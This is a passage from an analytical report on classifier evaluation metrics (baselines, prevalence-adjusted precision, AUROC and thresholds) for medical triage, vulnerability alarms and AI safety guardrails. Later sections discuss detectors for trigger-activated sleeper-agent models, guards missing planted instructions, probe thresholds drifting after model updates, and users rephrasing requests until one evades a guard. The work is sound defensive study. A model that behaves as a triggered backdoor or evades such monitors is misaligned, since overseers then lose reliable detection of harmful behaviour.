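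The control is a useful check on the whole procedure, because a model trained on shuffled labels that scored above every prior-only baseline would suggest a leak, for instance from the test answers into the prompts. Wang and colleagues admit that the comparison is not strict, because the shuffled run used a smaller set of 2,635 conversations. The difference probably matters little. The main training mix repeats the urgent and emergent conversations, but "routine" is still its most common label at 40.7% (computed here), so a model with nothing else to learn would probably predict "routine" there too.

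The control cannot support their further conclusion that the model learned from the rules' labels and not from the surface form of the conversations. If emergent conversations in the training data happened to be longer or to use certain phrases, shuffling would break that link too, and the model's performance would collapse in the same way. Ruling out such shortcuts requires a surface-cue baseline or a test on differently written cases. The Reddit posts partly serve as such a test, but the team had already used them to revise the rule table and choose between models. The team also settled the reference labels itself, so agreement with them measures conformity to its own policy.

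Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with the final label as part of the reward, agreed with the reference on only 45.3% of cases, ten points below always answering "routine", yet it found 18 emergencies. It ended 80 conversations without giving a label, and the team counted these as errors. On the other 121, it was right 75% of the time (computed here). If a nurse took over every conversation that ended without a label, those 80 would be extra work rather than errors.

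The best constant rule also changes with the test set. On 40 written eye cases from an outside source, always answering "emergent" is right 57.5% of the time. The untrained model scored 50.0%, an earlier version of the trained model scored 62.5% (two cases more than the constant rule), and GPT-5.5 scored 82.5%.

### Patient messages without a majority baseline

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sorted messages to an online doctor service into four levels: self-care, schedule a visit, urgent review within 48 hours, and emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 700 training messages. Two researchers, neither described as a clinician, reviewed its labels for another 300 test messages and changed 38% of them. The final test set had 144 self-care messages, 93 for a scheduled visit, 37 urgent ones and 26 emergencies.

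Zhou and Li lead with macro-F1, on which Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 0.475, but GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate, 5.3%. Zhou and Li give no majority baseline, which would be right on 48.0% of the test messages by always answering "self-care".

The paper's result tables list F1 instead of accuracy, but accuracy can be worked out from the published figures. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit only if it was right on 122 messages: 56 self-care messages, 16 emergencies and 50 in the two middle levels. For each pair of systems, the paper also counts the messages that only one of them got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 47 of these and GPT-4o-mini had 27, so Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 20 more messages, or 142 in total. The accuracies below and all scores for the constant rules are this report's own calculations.

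| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Emergencies found (of 26) | Urgent or emergency messages rated at least urgent (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 0.464 | 11 | 55 |
| Always "self-care" | 48.0% | 0.162 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.7% | 0.444 | 15 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.3% | 0.475 | 17 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.7% | 0.404 | 16 | 62 |
| Always "schedule a visit" | 31.0% | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |
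| Always "urgent" | 12.3% | 0.055 | 0 | 63 |
| Always "emergency" | 8.7% | 0.040 | 26 | 63 |

The model with the highest macro-F1 is slightly less accurate than always answering "self-care", but it is plainly more useful because it found 17 emergencies. Its macro-F1 of 0.475 is also well above the 0.25 of proportional guessing, though a reader who sees only that score would hardly guess that the model gets fewer than half of the messages right. These models are small and mostly older, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

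The training labels complicate the choice of baseline. The most common label among the 700 training messages was "schedule a visit", and a rule that always predicted it would be right on only 31.0% of the test set. BioBERT, a medical text model trained on those messages, was right on 43.0% (computed here), which beats this majority baseline but loses to the other one. The training labels also limited BioBERT's accuracy, because a classifier that copied Sonnet's labelling perfectly would agree with the reviewed labels only 62% of the time.

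GPT-4o-mini had a low under-triage rate, but it over-triaged many messages. Of its 178 errors, 16 were under-triage and the other 162, or 54% of all messages, were over-triage (computed here). Always answering "urgent" would give an under-triage rate of 8.7%, lower than BioBERT's 13.7% and the 9.0% and 10.7% of two of the language models.

Papers that report severe under-triage should define it, because two definitions are in use, and should also state the denominator. Zhou and Li count errors of at least two levels, whereas Wang and colleagues seem to count any urgent or emergent case labeled "routine". BioBERT's published severe under-triage rate of 30.8% cannot be a share of all 300 messages, because its total under-triage rate is less than half of that, but it does match 8 of the 26 emergencies.

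All four language models in the table had a severe under-triage rate of zero, with a bootstrap interval of zero to zero. That interval is far too narrow, because a bootstrap cannot produce an error that the sample does not contain. With no such error in 26 emergencies, an exact 95% interval runs from zero to 13% (computed here). Zhou and Li do warn that the zero does not guarantee safety.

They also tested a rule that accepts a label when two models agree and sends the other messages to a person. When Claude Haiku and Llama both answered "self-care", they were right on 46 of 47 messages. They were right 26.3% of the time when both answered "urgent" and 55.6% when both answered "emergency". Relative to each label's overall frequency, agreement makes "urgent" about twice as likely and "emergency" about six times as likely (computed here). But only agreement on "self-care" is safe to act on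 without a person, and it removes 47 of 300 messages from the queue.

### Counting the reports nobody has to read

Security tools that scan software for vulnerabilities raise many false alarms. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (Ni, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) studies alarms about packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In its test set, 137 of 189 alarms were real vulnerabilities, so labelling every alarm a vulnerability gives an F1 of 0.84.

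The best version of each main trained model scored between 0.886 and 0.915. Two other fine-tuned models reached only 0.863 and 0.866, and some training set-ups scored below the constant rule. The scanner's own exploit generator, which tries to build a working attack, also scored below the constant rule, with an F1 of 0.676. Yet it succeeded on 51% of the real vulnerabilities with no false alarms, and each working attack confirms that a vulnerability is real.

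Ni and colleagues then gave the harmless alarms more weight, up to four for every real one. The F1 of the constant rule, which flags everything, fell to 0.33, while the trained models scored between 0.57 and 0.67. Their lead grew from 0.05 to 0.07 in the original test to 0.24 to 0.34. In the version that kept the models fixed, the lead was 0.26 to 0.32, even though the models had not improved, because F1 no longer gave the constant rule a high score.

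The reweighting also changed the ranking of the models. A fine-tuned language model scored best on the original mix, but at one to four it scored 0.62, while XGBoost, a decision-tree method that needs much less compute, scored 0.65. The language model finds more of the real vulnerabilities (93% against 89%) but also flags more of the harmless alarms (about 27% against 21%, computed here). The test has only 52 harmless alarms, so the second difference is about three alarms, too few to say which model is better.

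For a team with a queue of reports, a more direct measure is how many it can leave unread. Ni and colleagues looked at the 119 test alarms that the exploit generator could not confirm, 67 of which were real. They asked how far down the list a reviewer must go to find 90% of the real ones.

| Order of the queue | Alarms to read |
|---|---|
| Random | 107 |
| Ranked by the fine-tuned language model | 74 |
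| Perfect | 61 |

The model saves 33 readings, 72% of the 46 that a perfect order would save. A rule that labels everything vulnerable gives every alarm the same rank, so it saves nothing over a random order. The same rule gets 92% of the best model's score on F1. Workload separates the model from this rule much better than F1 does because it gives no credit for real vulnerabilities that a reviewer would have found anyway.

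The link to the earlier measures is simple. If a system has a reviewer read a share f of the queue, a random selection of the same size would find a share f of the real cases. The gain over random reading is therefore

recall − f = (1 − π) × J

where π is the share of real cases in the queue and J is Youden's J (derived here). Like J, the gain is zero for every rule that ignores the input. The formula also shows a limit that no model can escape: when most of the queue is real, there is little work to save.

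That limit also affects Ni and colleagues' claim that, with the threshold set for 80% precision, the language model keeps 99.2% of the real vulnerabilities while sharply reducing the review of harmless alarms. At those rates, the model would flag about 170 of the 189 alarms, including 34 of the 52 harmless ones (computed here). The recall is excellent, but the reviewer would still have to check about nine in ten alarms.

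Radiotherapy incident reports show the trade-off between missed cases and reading time more clearly. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025), Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues tested a medical language model on 115 reports, 39 of them severe, and published its results for two settings. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Reports read | Severe reports found | Severe reports missed | Extra false alarms per extra severe report |
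|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 18 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 58 | 31 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 115 (all) | 39 | 0 | 6.1 |

Reading 23 reports gives higher accuracy (77% against 70%), but reading 58 gives a higher F1 (0.64 against 0.58). A department can use the last column to choose. Reading 58 is the best of the three options if a missed severe report is between 1.7 and 6.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and reading everything is best if it is more than 6.1 times as bad.

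Beidler and colleagues merged an ordered scale of six severity levels into two classes. "Minor" became low severity and everything from "potential serious" to "critical" became high, so missing a critical incident counts the same as missing a potentially serious one. The finer levels may not have been reliable enough to keep. In an earlier study at the same hospital, 28 staff members using a different, five-level scale reached an agreement of only 0.376, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

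A ranked queue needs no cut-off, but it still needs a baseline, and the fair one is the order reviewers already use. Freitas and colleagues built the system that orders incident queues in Microsoft's security product. They measured what share of its top ten incidents were also in the top ten that Microsoft's experts chose without seeing its ranking. The system scored 92.8%. A random order would score 9.5%, newest-first would score 13.7%, and sorting by the severity label that incidents already carry scores 52.1%. A system could therefore score far above chance and still do no better than sorting by severity.

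### A class that the classifier never predicts

Correcting a measured rate for a classifier's errors works only if the classifier uses every label at least sometimes. Lambros and Wilson (2026) ran into this limit in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares an expert ranking of risks with 6,639 labelled incidents. The ranking comes from OWASP, a software-security community that publishes a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson lead the list's working group, but their analysis is not an official OWASP release.

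Language models assigned the incidents to 20 risk categories, and the team corrected the count in each category for the classifier's precision and recall. But about 38% of the 1,200 incidents checked by a person belonged to none of the categories. Many were real harms from other kinds of AI, such as a biased hiring tool. According to Lambros and Wilson, the classifier behind their ranking never assigns the label "out of scope", so its recall on that label is zero and its accuracy on those 1,200 incidents cannot exceed about 62%. But the paper also reports that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope, which is hard to reconcile with zero recall, so the zero may apply to only one version of the labels.

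A hypothetical example shows why no correction can fix this. Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and a third group of incidents that belong to neither. The classifier labels 90% of A and 90% of B correctly, mistakes the rest of each for the other, and splits the third group evenly between A and B. It will then label half of all incidents A and half B whether the true shares of A, B and neither are 50%, 50% and 0%, or 31%, 31% and 38%, or 0%, 0% and 100%.

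Adjusting the scores of individual incidents for a new label frequency fails for a similar reason. If the classifier assigns a label zero probability, multiplying the label's odds by any factor leaves them at zero.

Balanced accuracy barely reflects the problem. The classifier scored 0.863, well above the 0.744 of the best of four large language models tested against it, although one of those models recognised 49% of the out-of-scope incidents. In a plain average of recalls over 21 labels, never using one label lowers the score by at most 4.8 points, even if that label covers more than a third of the items. Lambros and Wilson give a chance level of about 0.5, which suggests that they instead averaged two-class scores, each for one category against the rest. That method would also understate the error, because it spreads the wrongly filed incidents over 20 categories.

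The missing out-of-scope label matters less for ranking the categories than for counting the incidents in each. The classifier's ranking had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from the hand-checked incidents, but its counts are less trustworthy because some categories receive more of the misfiled incidents than others. People can estimate how many incidents are out of scope by labelling a random sample by hand. Finding out which of the remaining incidents are out of scope requires a classifier with an out-of-scope label or more people to read them.

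## When the label frequency in use differs from the test set

Some of the incident classifier's cases fitted none of its labels. Live data can also differ from a test set more simply, by containing the same kinds of items in different proportions. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay the same, but precision can change a lot.

### Precision at any prevalence

Of all the items a classifier reads, a share π × recall are unsafe ones that it flags, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are safe ones that it flags. The share of flags that are right is therefore

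precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR]

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the same relation in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [recall / FPR]

When a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 flags an item, the odds that the item is unsafe increase by a factor of 18 (recall/FPR = 0.90/0.05). The table shows the results for a million prompts, calculated for this report.

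| Prevalence of "unsafe" | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 0.486 | 0.948 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 0.018 | 0.950 | 0.925 |

Balanced accuracy is the same in all three rows and accuracy rises slightly, while the flags go from nearly all correct to nearly all wrong. For half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms in testing, it would take about 3,300 safe test items to bring the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate down to 0.09% (computed here).

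Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 0.565 and the ensemble's is 0.128. If half were synthetic, the precisions would be 0.99 and 0.94, and the ensemble finds about 6% more synthetic images (both computed here). A balanced test therefore makes the ensemble look like a reasonable choice.

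Like Youden's J, these calculations carry over to a new setting only if the items in each class are as easy to recognise there as in the test set, which was not the case for Llama Guard 3. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the guard flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items, but on AgentDojo it flagged 54% of planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless items. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be 9% with the first pair of rates and 5% with the second (computed here).

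### A self-harm detector meets real logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, built a detector from 40,000 Reddit posts, some from a forum about suicide and some from a forum for teenagers. After evaluating it on its test set, they ran it on 20,000 internal chatbot log entries that five annotators had labelled unanimously.

| | Reddit test posts | Chatbot logs |
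|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 99.35% |

The published rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 entries concerned self-harm, and that the detector found 32 of them and flagged 74 harmless entries (computed here). A classifier that never flagged anything would have been 99.56% accurate, slightly better than the detector. The counts also give an F1 of 32.8%, twice the 16.4% printed in the paper.

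Zhang and Ren say that false refusals make guardrails like this one almost unusable in practice. The share of flags that were wrong supports this, since it rose from 2% on the Reddit posts to 70% on the logs. But a harmless log entry was less likely to be flagged than a harmless Reddit post (about 1 in 270 against 1 in 56). If the error rates had stayed the same as on Reddit, the rarity of self-harm in the logs would have cut precision to about 20% (computed here). Actual precision was higher, at 30%, because the false-positive rate fell proportionally more than recall did.

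Prevalence cannot explain the loss of recall. Zhang and Ren suspected that machine-written text was part of the cause, so they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. They take this as evidence that machine and human text differ, since most paraphrases scored as very similar in meaning to the originals. But in one of their two published examples, the paraphrase omits the sentence in which the writer admits to feeling alone, so missing content may explain some of the drop.

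To fix this, Zhang and Ren collected harmless log entries that the detector had wrongly flagged and trained on them. A version that treated these entries as a third class found 83 of the 89 self-harm entries with 18 false alarms, and a version that used them in place of the teenagers' posts found 85 with 28 false alarms (counts computed here). Both easily beat a detector that never flags anything. The improvement may be overstated, because Zhang and Ren do not report keeping the 20,000 benchmark entries apart from the logs they trained on. Requiring five annotators to agree unanimously also removed ambiguous entries, which were probably the hardest.

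### Does a ranking measure avoid the problem?

Precision, recall and accuracy all need a threshold. A ranking measure uses the scores directly and summarises performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. A rule that ignores the input flags the same share of safe and unsafe items at any threshold, so its ROC curve is the diagonal and its AUROC is 0.5.

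AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A rule that ignores the input has a precision of π, the share of positives in the test set, no matter how many items it flags, so its AUPRC is also π. An AUPRC of 0.80 would be excellent on Meta's judge-validation set, where the trivial score is 0.083, but close to worthless on MaliciousSkillBench, where the trivial score is 0.771. AUROC has the same trivial score on every test set, but for that reason you can't infer precision in use from it.

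*PSA*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, argues against relying on AUROC for detectors of misaligned behaviour. Such behaviour is rare and serious, so detectors should be judged by how much of it they catch at an acceptably low false-positive rate. The point comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that confidently exposes one person in a thousand and guesses about the rest can have the same AUROC as one that does slightly better than chance on everybody, but only the first is a real threat.

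Two hypothetical detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. Detector A scores half of the unsafe items above every safe one and scores the other half no differently from safe items, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Detector B has the same AUROC, but its scores for the two classes form overlapping bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A detects 50% of the unsafe items and B detects 1.6% (computed here).

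The post recommends reporting recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes to spread out its low end. Its example is an Anthropic study of detectors for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. The detectors' AUROCs were all between about 97% and 99%. The precisions below are computed from recall figures for the study's main plot, which were given in a reply to the post.

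| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 72% | 20% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 47% | 8% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 16% | 2% |

A detector with a nearly perfect AUROC therefore misses three quarters of the bad cases at the strictest of these settings. Even at that setting, most of its flags are wrong if only one case in a thousand is bad.

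Recall at a very low false-positive rate depends on only a handful of safe items. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, reports AUROC along with recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.01%. Its main test uses 1,000 human-written texts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.1%, and the 0.01% figure is in effect the recall with no false alarms. A threshold just above the highest of the 1,000 human scores will flag about 0.1% of new human texts on average (computed here), ten times the stated rate.

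Defenders of ranking measures reply that any chosen threshold is arbitrary. *a generalization of roc auc for binary classifiers*, another forum post, points out that many metrics require converting scores to yes-or-no answers first, and that some, like F1, also assume a particular ratio of classes. A team comparing detectors may not know what false-positive rate its users will accept, and a badly placed threshold on a good detector is easy to fix.

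*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests both positions. A guardrail probe is a simple linear classifier that reads the internal states of the language model it protects. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 combinations of model update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any combination.

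A team that tracked only AUROC would not have noticed when its guard began blocking one harmless prompt in seven. Recalculating recall at a 1% false-positive rate could also miss the fault, because that calculation picks a new threshold each time. The fault shows up when the team runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimates how many the old threshold now flags. Across the model layers in the first half of the experiment, this estimate caught 92% of the damaging changes, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and raised no alarm on 90% of the other changes.

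But the defenders were right that the fault was easy to fix. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so the fix was to reset the threshold on harmless prompts, with no new labels. This brought the false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine combinations from the first half.

The best measure to lead with depends on how the scores will be used. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends AUROC and AUPRC when a team will act on the top-scoring items but hasn't decided how many, as with a review queue of uncertain length. For independent decisions, such as a guard blocking prompts one at a time, the paper recommends net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier score or log loss if it isn't. Flores and colleagues add that AUROC measures how a score would perform if it were perfectly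 calibrated, so it can overstate how reliable the actual scores are.

AUPRC is a common compromise for rare classes, but it is not simply a better version of AUROC. According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), AUROC weighs all false positives equally, while AUPRC weighs each by the inverse of the share of items the model flags at that score. Under AUPRC, a false positive when the model flags 1% of items counts ten times as much as one when it flags 10%. AUPRC therefore suits a team that will only look at the highest-scoring items much better than a team that must find nearly everything.

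### Training on the mix found in use

One possible response to mostly safe live data is to train on mostly safe data. Chu and colleagues tried this with TWGuard, their version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to Taiwan. They trained one version on data that were 7.2% unsafe, like their full pool, and another on a selection that was half unsafe. They tested both on the same 665 prompts, 133 of which were unsafe. The counts here are computed from the published rates.

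| Training data | Unsafe prompts found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,267 prompts, 7.2% unsafe | 125 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| 2,336 prompts, 50% unsafe | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.950 |

Chu and colleagues emphasise the drop in the false-positive rate from 0.9% for the second version to 0.2% for the first, which would matter a great deal if unsafe prompts were rare. If 0.1% of prompts were unsafe, precision would be 33% for the first version and 9% for the second (computed here). However, the two versions differ by only four false alarms. Even if the first version's one false alarm was also among the second's five, a paired test gives p = 0.125. One false alarm on 532 safe prompts is compatible with a true rate from 0.005% to 1%, so the first version's precision at 0.1% prevalence could be from 8% to 95%.

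The comparison also changes both the number of safe prompts and their proportion. Both training sets contain about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the natural one has about 15,100 safe prompts and the balanced one about 1,170 (computed here). The version trained on the natural set may raise fewer false alarms because that set has thirteen times as many safe prompts, regardless of their proportion.

*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of training variety and training ratio. It studies a classifier that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean surface and appear in about one image in twenty. Training on a wider variety of wave-free images raised precision by 0.045 at a recall of 80%. Moving the ratio of wave to wave-free training images closer to the real one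 did not help, and with the wider variety of images it lowered precision by 0.026. Small image networks differ greatly from language-model guards, but the result favours the variety explanation for TWGuard.

Correcting the scores for the new prevalence does not raise precision at a given recall, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. At 80% recall, for example, the same images are above the threshold before and after the correction.

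### Reporting three numbers

Pinelo and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is an evaluation problem. They propose reporting a classifier's performance on a balanced test set, on a test set with the label proportions expected in use, and on live data after deployment. They did this for their old classifier and its replacement. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall. They left the middle cell for the old classifier empty, and its values were calculated for this report.

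| Classifier | Balanced test | Expected proportions (5%) | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.794 / 0.964 | 0.17 / 0.964 | 0.192 / 0.963 |
| New | 0.996 / 0.827 | 0.927 / 0.827 | 0.794 / 0.669 |

For the old classifier, prevalence alone accounts for the fall from 0.79 to about 0.19. For the new one, the team fixed the threshold in advance and opened a sealed test set of 30,740 images once, which gave the prediction of 0.927. Experts then reviewed 41,906 live images between 22 July and 28 August 2026, and both precision and recall fell short. In an earlier check, on images reviewed about ten days after the team froze its data, AUROC was still 0.987 against 0.993, but the false-positive rate had already tripled. Shire and Kim found the same pattern after model updates.

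The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the review queue puts the highest-scoring images first. Of the reviewed images, 18.6% contained waves, far more than the expected 5%. Pinelo and colleagues reason that a higher share of wave images raises precision, so it cannot explain the disappointing result. If the reviewed images were typical of their class, precision at 5% prevalence would be only about 0.47 (computed here). If the reviewed flags were typical of all flags, 0.794 would be the right figure for current live use. But the experts saw too few of the doubtful flags, which makes 0.794 too high, and too few of the easy wave-free images, which probably makes 0.47 too low. The same selection may explain part of the fall in AUROC to 0.933.

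Much of the method carries over to safety classifiers. The three precision figures are already available for Zhang and Ren's detector: 98% on a roughly balanced test set, about 20% when recalculated for the prevalence in the logs, and 30% when measured on the logs. The recalculated figure was a much better forecast of the measured precision than the test figure, but only measurement on the logs could show that recall would fall from 96% to 36%.

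Calculating precision requires a prevalence, which may be unknown for harmful prompts or misbehaving agents. Even the wave service's 5% is an estimate from its own selectively reviewed images. A safety team can instead report precision at several plausible prevalences. For the classifier at the start of this section, precision is 2% at a prevalence of 0.1% and 49% at a prevalence of 5%. Publishing recall and the false-positive rate lets readers calculate precision at any other prevalence.

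The share of live traffic that a classifier flags is easy to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's guard flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial where it ran alongside the live system. That figure includes both correct and incorrect flags, so the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, but precision and recall cannot be calculated from it.

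Estimating precision in use requires reviewing a random sample of the flags. Estimating recall takes far more reviewing, because the misses are among the items the classifier passed. At 0.1% prevalence, the example classifier misses one unsafe item in about 9,500 passed ones (computed here), so finding ten misses by random sampling would mean reading about 95,000 items. Sampling high-scoring items at a higher rate reduces the work, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and the team weights the results accordingly. Pinelo and colleagues could not apply such weights because their queue did not select items randomly, and they recommend random selection for the next round.

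People also differ from ocean waves in that they react to the classifier. Suppose the example guard works on traffic that is 5% unsafe, and half of the harmful requests stop because people learn that it blocks them. Its precision falls from 49% to 32% (computed here), although it makes no more mistakes per item than before and has prevented harm. Other users will rephrase their requests until one gets through, which lowers recall. A team that reviews only flagged items will not see this drop, because the successful attempts were not flagged.
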